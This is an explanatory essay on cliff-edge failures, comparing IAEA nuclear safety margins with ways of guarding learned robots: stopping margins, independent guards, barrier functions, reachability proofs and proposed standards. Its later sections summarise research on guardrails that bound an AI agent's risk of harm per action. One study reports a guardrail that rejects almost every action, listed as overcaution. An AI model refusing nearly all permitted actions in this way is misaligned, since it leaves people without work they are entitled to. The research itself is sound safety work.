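Suppose the plant needs one pump and one source of electricity to cool the reactor. The pump fails when floodwater in the yard reaches 50 cm. One generator fails at 30 cm, but another stands on a platform and works until 150 cm. Cooling therefore fails at 50 cm, even though the plant still has electricity. Raising the platform would not change that, because the pump is the weakest point.

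In the example, the yard is 50 cm deep when the sea is 6.4 cm above the wall, and 100 cm deep when the sea is 10.2 cm above it. Raising the pump so that it works until the yard is 100 cm deep, twice the original depth, therefore gains the operator less than 4 cm of sea level, while making the wall a metre higher would gain a full metre.

Both the load and the limit are uncertain. Suppose engineers estimate that the worst flood in 10,000 years would reach 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The original pump fails at about 6.06 metres, so there is a 1.7% chance that the true 10,000-year flood is high enough to stop it. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the chance is 14%. The IAEA notes that data on events this rare are lacking, so estimates depend on models and need ample margins.

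Engineers have the most experience guarding against abrupt failures caused by earthquakes. The IAEA's *SSG-89 Evaluation of Seismic Safety for Nuclear Installations* describes the need to show that new designs have enough margin above the design earthquake to avoid cliff edge effects. In countries with low or medium earthquake risk, engineers usually check that shaking 50% stronger than the design level would not damage the reactor core.

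A check at 150% of the design earthquake covers all weaker earthquakes only if stronger shaking is always worse. Otherwise, a plant could pass at 150% and fail at 120%. The assumption is roughly true of most structures, and deeper water is nearly always worse than shallow water, so engineers can look for a single limit and locate it with few tests.

### Accidents beyond the design basis

A plant's design basis includes a set of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, that its safety systems must control. Engineers analyse these accidents assuming a pessimistic starting condition for the plant and the single equipment failure that would most weaken the safety systems.

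Design extension conditions are accidents that are more severe than design basis accidents or involve additional failures. Examples are a loss of all alternating-current power and a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. In its 2024 guide to these conditions, the IAEA divides them into accidents without significant fuel damage and accidents in which the core melts.

Engineers may use more realistic assumptions for design extension conditions, because adding pessimistic assumptions to an already extreme accident could make any design fail. For accidents without significant fuel damage, the IAEA still recommends that engineers show adequate margins against cliff edge effects. Uncertainties are likely to be much larger once the core melts.

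If a flood rises above the design level and causes a plant to lose power, the design extension condition is the loss of power inside the plant, while the flood is the external event. Engineers therefore have to consider both how high the water might rise and what the plant would do after several systems failed, whatever the cause.

A nuclear plant has five levels of defence, ranging from preventing faults to emergency action outside the plant. The IAEA acknowledges that these levels can never be fully independent, because they share elements such as the control room, its crew and the containment building around the reactor. This matters because two protective systems provide little more protection than one if the same flood can disable both.

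### What practical elimination requires

For some very serious accidents, the IAEA wants designers to do more than add margin. Designers must "practically eliminate" accident sequences that could lead to an early or large radioactive release. A release is early if people nearby need protection but probably can't get it in time. It is large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough.

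Designers can show that a sequence of events leading to an abrupt failure is physically impossible, or show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. For example, a spent nuclear fuel pool could lose its water through a broken pipe. The IAEA describes pipe layouts and devices that prevent siphoning, so that a break cannot drain the pool below the level needed for shielding. These measures do not stop an uncooled pool from boiling dry, so it also needs reliable cooling and a way to add water.

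For new designs, the IAEA expects that large or early radioactive releases caused by events inside the plant could be rarer than one per million reactor-years. This limit applies to all causes combined, so ten kinds of accident that each occur twice in 10 million reactor-years would together exceed it.

The world's reactors have not run long enough to confirm that releases happen less than once in a million reactor-years. By the 3/N rule, 95% confidence would require 3 million reactor-years without a release, and reactors have run for only about 20,000 in total. The figure must therefore come from models of how equipment fails. The IAEA does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient evidence or as a reason to leave out a reasonable safety measure. Designers must protect the containment against a melted core even if they calculate that the core will almost never melt.

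The agency also recommends treating external hazards separately, because it may be impossible to show that a sufficiently destructive flood or earthquake occurs less than once in a million years. Designers have to rely more on margins for these hazards.

### Does this work for learned systems?

The IAEA wrote SSR-2/1 mainly for water-cooled reactors on land and allows designers to apply it to other reactors "with judgement". Applying it to robots or cars is reasoning by analogy and goes well beyond the agency's requirements.

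There is a good case for comparing machine learning safety to nuclear safety, because nuclear regulators also face failures that are too rare to count. They examine how a system behaves outside its normal conditions rather than treating a lack of accidents as proof that no cliff edge exists. A robotics company could do the same by making the floor more slippery, the load heavier or the sensor dropouts longer until its robot no longer stopped before a mock edge.

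The IAEA writes that it is very difficult to demonstrate that a nuclear plant's control software is free of errors. Designers of new plants therefore commonly assume that systems using the same software could fail together, and add an independent backup of a different design. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to neural networks. If 1,000 robots run the same network, they share its mistakes, and a second copy of the network in each robot would not be an independent backup.

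The main difficulty is that a learned system may have no single load for engineers to raise. If it has five inputs with ten values each, raising one input for every combination of the other four would take 10,000 sweeps. Engineers also cannot assume that harder conditions always produce worse results, since Autoware once braked at Mcity with less time to spare than it had in a run where it failed to brake. Nobody had written down which combination of inputs would make Autoware fail to brake, whereas a nuclear plant's engineers know the height of its sea wall.

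Machine learning developers also have much less time and money for safety analysis. A power plant costs billions and changes slowly, so a detailed study of its weak points can stay useful for years. A company that retrains its network every month could release more than 60 versions before the IAEA publishes its next design standard, and each version could have different thresholds. Even within the nuclear industry, the IAEA (2022) found that some of its standards do not fully apply to, or are not sufficient for, innovative reactor designs at an early stage.

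Robotics companies can crash a robot repeatedly without endangering anyone, and what they learn applies to every robot with the same hardware and software. Their engineers can therefore measure some limits that nuclear engineers have to calculate.

The nuclear approach is most useful when a hazard is known to grow with a physical change, such as higher speed, less grip or a shorter distance to an edge. It protects much less against an unknown threshold in a network, because nobody knows which quantity needs a margin. Practical elimination can still help when the harm itself has a simple physical cause. For example, a kerb that the robot cannot climb or break would prevent it from driving off the dock, whatever its network had learned.

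## Can margins, proofs and separate guards cover what tests miss?

Margins, proofs and separate guards can cover much of what tests miss, but each depends on a different condition. A stopping margin works only if the robot detects the hazard. A proof applies to a real machine only as far as the machine behaves like the model. A guard adds little if it fails when the system it protects does. None of these conditions requires risk to vary smoothly. However, some newer methods build proofs from data, and many of these again need a Lipschitz constant.

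### How far from the edge must the robot brake?

Suppose the dock robot drives straight at the edge at speed v. It takes t seconds to react and then slows at a constant rate a, so the distance it needs to stop is

v · t + v²/(2a).

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 m to stop. The sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 cm, so a margin of five standard deviations adds 0.10 m, and the robot should react when the sensor reads 0.55 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot will be too close to stop only about 3 times in 10 million.

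The drop is still sudden, but engineers don't need to know how steeply the risk rises there, because the robot stops first. Every value in the formula must be realistic, though. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², it needs 0.70 m to stop and ends up 15 cm past the edge. Slow computing also uses up the margin because, as *Physical AI* points out, the world keeps moving while a robot senses and calculates. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 10 cm further for every extra tenth of a second.

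No margin helps if the sensor misses the edge altogether, because the robot then never brakes.

### A guard with its own sensor

Engineers can add a guard, a separate device that uses a second sensor to detect the edge and brakes if the main system does not. If each sensor misses the edge once in 10,000 approaches and the misses are independent, both miss it on the same approach only once in 100 million.

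Sensors often fail for the same reason, though. Let q be the rate at which each sensor misses the edge, and c the share of misses whose cause blinds both. The probability that both miss is then

c · q + ((1 − c) · q)².

When q is 0.0001 and c is 5%, shared causes contribute 5 in a million and coincidences contribute 0.009 in a million. The table assumes 20 approaches an hour.

| Sensors | Both miss the edge | Average time between double misses |
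|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 1 in 100 million | 5 million hours |
| 5% of misses share a cause | 1 in 200,000 | 10,000 hours |
| The same, but the guard's separate misses are ten times rarer | 1 in 200,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1% of misses share a cause | 1 in a million | 50,000 hours |

Making the guard's sensor ten times better at everything except the shared causes changes the chance of a double miss by less than 0.2%. Cutting the shared causes from 5% to 1% makes a double miss five times rarer. Evidence that the two sensors fail independently is therefore more useful than a better sensor.

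Such evidence is hard to get by counting. In a million approaches, the main sensor misses the edge about 100 times. Even if the guard saw the edge all 100 times, the 3/N rule means that shared causes could still account for up to 3% of the misses, or three double misses per million approaches. To support a rate of one double miss per 100 million approaches, engineers would need about 30,000 misses by the main sensor, all caught by the guard. One robot would take 1,700 years to produce that many.

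Most of the evidence has to come from the design. A camera and a laser scanner both depend on light returning from the floor, so a puddle could make both fail. A small wheel on an arm, which drops when the floor ends, doesn't use light. But the wheel detects the edge only when it gets there, so either the arm has to stick out 45 cm ahead of the robot or the robot has to slow down. At 0.3 m/s, the robot needs only 8 cm to stop.

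Engineers can also stage the conditions that blind the main sensor, such as wet concrete or low sun, and check whether the guard still detects the edge. If it detects the edge 1,000 times in a row, it probably misses it in at most 0.3% of such cases. This limit applies only to the conditions they staged, in the proportions they staged them.

Software guards can also fail for the same reasons as the systems they guard. Obi and colleagues built SafeGate, which checks commands to a robot controlled by a language model and uses fixed rules to authorise each command, reject it or refer it back to a person. They warn that checks against constraints written in advance are "structurally blind" to whatever the engineers did not think of. SafeGate therefore uses a language model to list the hazards of each command, and refers the command to a person if a listed hazard matches none of its templates.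 This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen hazards, but the rules apply only to hazards on the list. If the robot's planner and the model that writes the list miss the same hazard, neither will stop the command.

### When stopping is dangerous

A guard that can only stop the robot depends on stopping being safe. If the dock robot carries a tall stack of boxes and brakes at 2 m/s², the stack could topple onto someone. Braking at 0.6 m/s² would keep it upright, but the robot would then need 1.03 m to stop, and the margin would grow from 0.55 m to 1.13 m.

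*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification programs. In one test problem, a spacecraft approaching a target may have to abort. The report on nonlinear systems, which has the same title (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), specifies that the craft is uncontrolled after an abort, so it could coast into the target. In the simpler version of the problem, an initial analysis indicated that aborting is safe until about minute 250. After that, aborting may itself cause the collision. Engineers therefore have to analyse the guard's action as carefully as the behaviour it interrupts.

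False alarms are a more ordinary problem. If each of two sensors detects an edge that isn't there once in 200 approaches, and either can stop the robot, it stops needlessly about once in 100 approaches, or every five hours. Workers may then switch the guard off. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces needless stops to about one in 13,000 approaches if the false alarms are independent, but the guard still fails if a puddle blinds all three sensors.

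### Correcting the command

A guard can also change a command just enough to keep the robot safe. Engineers often design such guards with a control barrier function, a function b(x) that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The guard enforces

db/dt + α · b ≥ 0,

where db/dt is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to do so more slowly as it gets closer, and at the boundary itself b may not fall any further. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, describe the standard way to apply this. At each moment, the guard takes the command from the planner and finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality.

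For the dock robot, let the command be the speed u, and let b be the clearance minus 0.30 m. The 0.30 m allows for 10 cm of sensor error and 20 cm of travel during the reaction time. Driving at speed u makes b fall at the rate u, so with α at 2 per second the rule becomes

u ≤ 2 · (clearance − 0.30).

The guard allows a planned speed of 1 m/s as long as the clearance is at least 0.80 m. It cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s at a clearance of 0.55 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.35 m. The robot never has to brake harder than 2 m/s².

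The barrier function partly answers the objection that wide margins make robots useless. A rule that keeps the robot at least 0.55 m from the edge would prevent it from placing a box 0.40 m from the edge, but the barrier function lets it move there slowly, at 0.2 m/s.

In the model, a robot that starts in the safe region never leaves it. This guarantee holds for the real robot only if the wheels follow the command and the sensor detects the edge. It also requires b to change continuously over time. Suppose a parked truck's bed is level with the dock, and the robot's map marks it as floor. When the truck drives off, the clearance drops instantly from 3 m to 0.2 m. b then jumps from positive to negative without passing through the slow zone near the boundary, and a robot moving at 1 m/s can no longer stop in time.

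A guard that corrects commands can also leave the robot safe but stuck. If a new obstacle blocks the whole planned route, small corrections may only push the robot up against it. Zhang and colleagues first steer the planner towards a different kind of path it has already learned, such as one that passes the obstacle on the other side. A barrier function then makes any remaining corrections. In their navigation and robot-arm experiments, robots stayed safe and reached their goals more often than with path correction alone.

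Zhang and colleagues' analysis assumes a Lipschitz limit on how fast the path changes as the planner's internal setting changes. They say that training encourages this but does not guarantee it. In some cases, there is a geometric reason to doubt it. On a flat floor, a path cannot shift gradually from the left of a pillar to the right without passing through the pillar. So the steering must either cross settings that produce a collision or make the path jump.

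### A guard on a real robot arm

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) shows how such a guard can help in practice, through experiments on a Franka robot arm. The arm used camera images and two control programs that had learned from human demonstrations. Such programs tend to fail when the images are unlike those in the demonstrations.

Ahmed and colleagues generated artificial views from positions around the demonstrated paths. They gave each position a safety score, which was positive if the camera could see the goal and the view resembled those the program's vision network was trained on. A recovery controller then changed the arm's movements only as much as needed to keep the score positive.

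| Control program and setting | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Crossway Diffusion, real arm | 55–62% | 85–87% |
| Diffusion Policy, real arm, smallest set of trials | 65% | 84% |
| Crossway Diffusion, simulation | 91–93% | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy, simulation | 40–70% | 98–99% |

These figures come from scenes without clutter. When the simulation included an object of the same shape in a different colour, Crossway Diffusion improved from about 50% to about 80%.

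The gains are large, but they measure completed tasks, not avoided harm. The formal result guarantees that an arm that stays in the safe region will eventually reach its goal, yet the real arm failed in roughly one trial in seven. The guarantee assumes that nothing new hides the goal, that the arm can move freely in any direction, and that the safety score is Lipschitz. A hand suddenly covering the camera violates the first assumption and could violate the last.

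There are also two reasons to be cautious about the paper. Ahmed and colleagues describe 20 to 50 real trials per setting, but some of their success rates, such as 87%, don't match a whole number of successes in 50 trials. The printed inequality for the recovery controller also has the wrong sign, so at the boundary it would allow the arm to leave the safe region but not to re-enter it. This is presumably a misprint, given how much the controller helped.

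### Calculating everything that could happen

A test follows one path, while reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state a model can reach from a range of starting states. If that set contains no unsafe states, the model is safe for every starting state in the range, including those that fall between an engineer's test cases.

Suppose the dock robot's speed is between 0.9 and 1.0 m/s, its reaction time between 0.1 and 0.2 s, and its braking between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². It starts to react when its sensor reads 0.55 m to the edge, and that reading is wrong by at most 10 cm. In the best case, the robot stops 38 cm before the edge. In the worst case, it needs 48 cm to stop but has only 45 cm, so it overshoots the edge by 3 cm. If it starts to react at a reading of 0.60 m instead, it always stops between 2 and 43 cm before the edge.

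With more complicated motion, programs can rarely calculate the exact set, so they enclose it in simpler shapes such as boxes. The proof is valid if the enclosure contains no unsafe states. If it contains some, the system may still be safe, because the enclosure is always larger than the exact set.

In one problem that Geretti and colleagues describe, a car follows a planned path through a traffic scene despite errors in measurement and control. Three of the six programs proved that the car avoids collisions, in 32, 152 and 573 seconds. The fastest program solved an easier version of the problem, because it assumed that each disturbance stays constant instead of varying over time.

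A barrier certificate proves safety without following the motion step by step. It is a function whose value never rises as the system moves, and whose value in every unsafe state is higher than in any starting state. While the dock robot brakes at 2 m/s², for example, the quantity

v²/4 − clearance

stays constant. If the robot starts braking at 1 m/s with 0.35 m left, the value is −0.10. At the edge the clearance is zero, so the value there would be at least zero, and the robot can't reach it.

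A certificate can prove a system safe for unlimited time. One program in the competition took 4.4 seconds to prove that a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions stays safe forever, although the original problem asked for only 20 units of time. The same program's certificate for a pair of oscillators holds only to within a numerical tolerance of one in 10 million. If engineers find no certificate, they still don't know whether the system is safe, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*.

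### Models that contain the jumps

A hybrid system model represents sudden changes directly, as switches between modes that each have their own law of motion. For each possible switch, the model specifies the condition that triggers it and how values such as speed change. This literature calls the trigger condition a "guard", which is unrelated to the safety device. Engineers don't need one Lipschitz constant for the whole system, because the model includes the jumps between modes.

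Suppose the dock robot brakes at 2 m/s² with an ordinary load but at 0.6 m/s² with a tall one. If the model includes both modes, reachability analysis shows that a robot that reacts at 0.60 m can go over the edge with a tall load. It shows this whether the robot carries tall loads every day or once in 10,000 trips, while a test drive would probably miss the rarer case.

The same example shows the main objection to proofs. If the engineers leave the gentle braking out of the model, the proof that 0.60 m is enough is still mathematically correct, but the robot falls. The simulators that Aguilar Martín studied failed in the same way when they left out a wall.

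A small change to the modelled scenario can also reverse the result of a safety proof. *Verse* (2026), a verification program for groups of vehicles, proved that three cars on straight lanes would keep their distance while one of them changed lanes to avoid another. When one line of the scenario was changed to make the lanes curved, it found a possible violation after the car merged left. In another scenario, a guard-like rule made a drone dodge a second drone by moving down, which took it into a forbidden zone.

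*Verse* can include sensor error, for example an error of up to 0.5 m in the measured position of every other car. This widens the range of places where a car might start to change lanes, and the program checks all of them. But such a model does not cover a sensor that completely fails to detect the other car, and neither did the stopping margin. The model also allows vehicles to switch modes only at the end of a time step, so it can miss a trigger that lasts less than one step.

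The precision of a proof can still depend on smoothness within a single mode. Verse usually simulates each vehicle's motion without access to the underlying equations, and one of its methods fits a bound on how quickly neighbouring paths move apart. If the controller's output jumps, perhaps because a motor has only a few speed settings, the bound has to cover the jump, which makes the result less precise.

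### How large a system can verifiers handle?

The number of variables matters less than one might expect, at least for systems with linear equations and no jumps. Jumps at uncertain times are harder to handle. The table shows results from the two competition reports and from Verse.

| Problem | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block, linear, no jumps | 125,000 variables | Proved in 20 minutes; neither program solved the version with a million |
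| Car drivetrain with a gap between its gears | 51 variables, 3 modes | Both programs succeeded, in 0.009 and 227 s |
| Electric brake | 1,001 jumps at nearly fixed times | Both programs succeeded, in 0.17 and 32 s |
| Spacecraft, linear, abort at minute 120 | 4 variables, 3 modes | Both programs succeeded, in 1.2 and 11 s |
| Spacecraft, linear, abort at any time up to minute 240 | 4 variables, 3 modes | One of two programs succeeded, in 239 s |
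| Spacecraft, nonlinear, abort between minutes 120 and 150 | 4 variables, 3 modes | Three of six programs succeeded, in 37 to 141 s |
| Seven vehicles in Verse | 37 discrete states | 90 s |

The spacecraft is the clearest example of the difficulty. The program has to follow only one switch if the abort happens at a known minute, but if the abort can happen at any time, it has to follow a new set of paths from every possible moment. Geretti and colleagues report that one program could not handle the nonlinear version because it produced too many paths and had no way to merge them.

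Combining machines also multiplies their modes. Two 625-mode machines have 390,625 combinations of modes, the size of a test problem in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025). The paper's method first searches a simplified model for a route to the unsafe states, then concentrates the detailed calculation on that route. This can find a danger quickly, but a proof of safety has to rule out every route.

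Overestimates make the growth worse. When Verse analysed three cars on an imported road map, it explored 7 discrete states with a tighter method and 49 with a looser one. The looser method's larger sets triggered switches that the tighter method had ruled out.

All of these models are far simpler than a driverless car that steers from camera images. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, judged the models used for formal proofs less realistic than simulation tests or road tests, because detailed models are too large to verify. They also judged proofs the easiest to redo after a change to the system. That would help a company that retrains its network every month, provided the proof concerns a simple guard and not the network itself. Researchers also work on proofs about the network, and the 2026 competition had a separate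 category for neural network controllers, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cover in a third *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

### Certificates built from data

Engineers often have no reliable equations for a machine, but they can still look for a barrier certificate by running the machine, or a simulator, from many starting states and checking the certificate's conditions on each run. This leaves open what happens in the states they did not try.

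Samari and colleagues describe two general answers. The scenario approach draws starting states at random. If the certificate has k adjustable numbers, and engineers accept a chance η of an unlucky sample, they need about

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + k)

samples to conclude that the conditions fail in at most a share ε of states. With 10 adjustable numbers, a share of 0.1% and a one-in-a-million chance of bad luck, N is about 48,000. This doesn't require smoothness. But the remaining 0.1% could be a strip along the edge of the dock, and a robot that works there might enter it every day.

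The other answer uses a grid and leaves no gaps. Engineers choose samples so that every state lies within a distance r of one of them. They express the certificate's conditions as a quantity that must be zero or less everywhere. If its highest value at the samples is μ, and it has Lipschitz constant L, the certificate is valid everywhere when

μ + L · r ≤ 0.

This is the covering argument with a certificate's conditions in place of a test's margin, so it fails in the same way when the machine's behaviour changes abruptly.

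The number of samples also grows very quickly. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the size of the grid. With n variables, the spacing between samples is w = 2r/√n, and the total is

N = ⌈R₁/w⌉ × ⌈R₂/w⌉ × … × ⌈Rₙ/w⌉,

where each R is the range of one variable and the brackets mean rounding up. If every variable runs from 0 to 1 and r is 0.05, the formula gives these totals:

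| Variables | Samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 225 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million billion |

Mulagaleti and Del Prete reduce the number of samples by spacing them more widely deep inside the safe region, where the certificate has a larger margin. In their example, a simulated system with two variables, this cut the number from 2,788,210 to 273,676, and the check took 15 seconds on a laptop. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

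The certificate's weak point is the Lipschitz constant, the upper limit it needs on how fast the system's response can change. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating it by sampling many pairs of states and taking the steepest change found between any pair. As they acknowledge, this gives only a lower limit on the constant. Huang and colleagues showed that a limit 32 times too low could still pass their check. Mulagaleti and Del Prete leave better estimates to other work, but suggest calculating the constant from the system's equations when engineers have them.

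Engineers can sometimes replace the Lipschitz constant with a fact about the machine. If they know that its equations are linear, a single varied run can contain enough data to describe it completely, but linearity assumes that there are no jumps. Monotonicity, the knowledge that more of something never makes the result better, is more useful for sudden failures because it can allow for jumps. If a faster approach always means a longer stopping distance, a robot that stops in time at 1 m/s will also stop in time at every lower speed, even if its software switches to gentler braking above 0.9 m/s and the stopping distance jumps there. The assumption would be false if the software instead used gentler braking below 0.9 m/s. Engineers make the same kind of assumption when they check a nuclear plant only at 150% of its design earthquake.

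## What would a standard for sudden failures have to require?

A standard for sudden failures would have to make manufacturers show what their system does in the specific conditions where its risk could jump, because an average failure rate can hide them. Six requirements would do most of this. Manufacturers would:

- declare where they assume smoothness, and justify it
- list the known edges, modes and triggers
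- test on both sides of each one
- keep risk below a limit in every listed condition as well as on average
- add a guard where harm could be severe
- reassess the system when its exposure or software changes.

Researchers and official bodies have proposed four of these duties in some form. The duties to declare smoothness and to test on both sides are inferences from evidence on how tests miss failures.

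### Declaring the smoothness assumption

Engineers can't collect data for every possible input to a learned component. The National Academies conclude that safety therefore "depends on assuming a form of smoothness," meaning that the right response to an input between two training examples should lie between the responses to those examples. A standard should require manufacturers to declare this assumption, because auditors can only challenge an assumption that is written down, although the National Academies do not propose this requirement.

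A declaration would need to name the quantity, the range of conditions, the limit on how fast the quantity can change, and the reason for believing that limit. *EigenSafe* (2025), a method for estimating how safe a robot's controller is, includes a partial example. It assumes that the probabilities of the robot's next state change continuously, on the grounds that mechanical motion is mostly continuous and random noise smooths out the jumps caused by contact.

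An auditor could raise two objections. First, noise smooths a jump only if it acts before the jump. If a robot's stopping point varies randomly by a few millimetres, its chance of crossing the dock edge changes gradually with the command. But if the only randomness is in where the robot lands in the yard, commands that stop it 1 mm short of the edge and take it 1 mm past still have completely different results. Second, a continuous function can be extremely steep, so the declaration would need to state the steepest slope as a number.

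### Listing edges, modes and triggers

*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), an opinion article about driverless taxis, proposes that manufacturers identify high-risk situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road layouts or the safety of people nearby. Manufacturers would then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each situation and what happens when its confidence drops. Tsipursky notes that crash counts do not include failures such as blocking an ambulance.

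Engineers already have methods for drawing up such lists. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one in which they consider what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent.

For a learned system, the list also has to include triggers inside the software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's sensors classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the software never worked out her path. If Uber's engineers had listed "the label of an object changes" as a trigger, they could have tested it by pulling a dummy with a bicycle across a track.

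### Tests at boundaries and kinks

The most detailed proposal for placing tests at such points dates from April 2026. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, define a minimum scenario set as the smallest set of tests that meets four rules. Engineers first divide each input, such as speed or road friction, into ranges, and call each combination of ranges a cell. The rules then require:

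- a minimum number of tests in every cell that engineers track
- where feasible, a test at both ends of every range and at any "safety-relevant kinks", points where the system's response changes abruptly
- tests of every combination of ranges for any two (or three) influential inputs
- a minimum number of tests for each way the function can malfunction, such as swerving too late.

The rule on combinations keeps the number of tests manageable. Five inputs of ten ranges each have 100,000 full combinations, but 100 tests can in principle be nearly enough to cover every pair of ranges from different inputs. But these tests can miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once.

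The rule on range ends and kinks comes closest to what a standard for sudden failures would need, but it requires only one test at each point, and a single test at a switch shows what happens on only one side. Programmers already test both sides of the boundaries they know about, and a standard could require the same at physical edges and changes of mode.

For the number of tests per cell, Arab and colleagues give

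n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured success rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. To measure the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, engineers need 738 tests. That is the confidence for one cell. To be 95% confident about 100 cells at once, they need 1,659 tests in each.

Arab and colleagues applied their approach to a simulated car approaching a T-junction blocked by a truck. They used a coarse grid of 25 simulations and a fine grid of 1,165 to find the time to collision at which the car could no longer avoid the truck. The coarse grid was off by up to half a second compared with the fine one. The edge was sharp, since at all but 22 points of the fine grid the car either avoided the truck or had an unavoidable high-speed collision. The study ran only one simulation at each point, so it shows how to map an edge but does not test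 the sample-size formula.

The same case shows a weakness in testing the ends of each range separately. Braking alone avoids the truck only if the time to collision is above about

v/(2μg),

where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, the limit is 0.71 seconds on a dry road (μ = 1) and 1.42 seconds if friction halves. The edge therefore runs diagonally through the ranges, and tests at their ends may all land far from it. Engineers who know the formula can avoid this by testing just above and just below the calculated limit at several speeds and levels of friction. For a threshold that a neural network has learned, there is no formula, and they would have to search for it first.

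### Limits in each condition

A standard would also need a separate limit for each listed condition, because an average limit barely restricts failures in rare conditions. For example, if the standard allows the dock robot an average of one fall per 100,000 approaches, it might set a limit of one fall per 10,000 approaches in low sun.

The National Academies recommend something similar for the parts of a system. Designers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each learned component in each scenario, with lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. During training, better performance in common situations could then not make up for poor performance in rare ones. The National Academies find that current components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their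 operating conditions.

These limits depend on how finely the catalogue divides operating conditions. A single "low sun" category could hide a much higher risk when the concrete is also wet, and a manufacturer would find it easier to pass with broad categories. The system may also be unsure which condition it is in. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well learned components perform in different situations, therefore treats it as uncertain whether a situation belongs to a category such as rain or night.

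### Bounding the risk of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) goes further by proposing a limit on the probability of harm in every context, which a guardrail would check before each action. The method is meant for powerful AI systems, but the dock robot can illustrate it.

The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a probability, which the guardrail updates with new data, and each predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose the robot is about to approach the edge with a tall load.

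| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of a fall if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes normally | 90% | 0.01% |
| It brakes more gently with tall loads | 8% | 60% |
| Its map shows the edge in the wrong place | 2% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by each theory's probability, is 6.6%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the approach. Bengio and colleagues instead multiply each theory's probability by its predicted risk, choose the theory with the highest product and use that theory's risk. In this case, the theory of gentle braking has the highest product, so the guardrail uses its predicted risk of 60% and blocks the approach.

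With enough independent data, this figure is at least as high as the true risk, but the proof does not establish how much data is enough. A second version, which doesn't assume independence, keeps every theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It then uses the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that this figure never falls below the true risk. For example, if the true theory started at 20% and δ is 5%, α must be below 1%. The guardrail would then keep all three theories in the table and assume a risk of 90%.

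Both versions allow for sudden changes in risk, because a theory can include them. But both require that the true theory be on the list with a probability above zero, and that someone has specified what counts as harm. If no theory on the list includes the switch to gentle braking, the guarantee fails.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. When α was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. They list overcaution and the amount of computation required among the open problems.

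Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Similarly, under a limit of one fall in 10,000 approaches, a dock robot that makes 80,000 approaches a year could still fall eight times in that year.

Later work only partly addresses this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to predict consequences without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues distinguish the risk limit for each answer from the limit for the whole deployment. They warn that many individually acceptable risks could add up, and say that developers must check or assume that the total stays within the limit. Their safety theorem depends on quantities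 that nobody can calculate directly, and it does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, such as a robot missing an unknown edge.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the system instead hands control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. The paper proves that the system's own policy will not cause any given simple type of event until a mentor has caused one, but leaves a practical version to future work. A regulator couldn't yet use any of these methods to approve a robot. A standard could still adopt the idea of one limit per use and another for the total.

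### Evidence and guards for learned components

Industry has recognised for years that learned components need different evidence. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, lists probabilistic assessment, robustness and verifiability among seven main challenges.

The National Academies recommend that separate teams build and check each component, and that the checking team collect its own data. Each component should also report its uncertainty accurately, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. A novelty detector should raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. But engineers can test the detector only on novelties they already know about, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before deployment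 whether these are representative of those the system will encounter.

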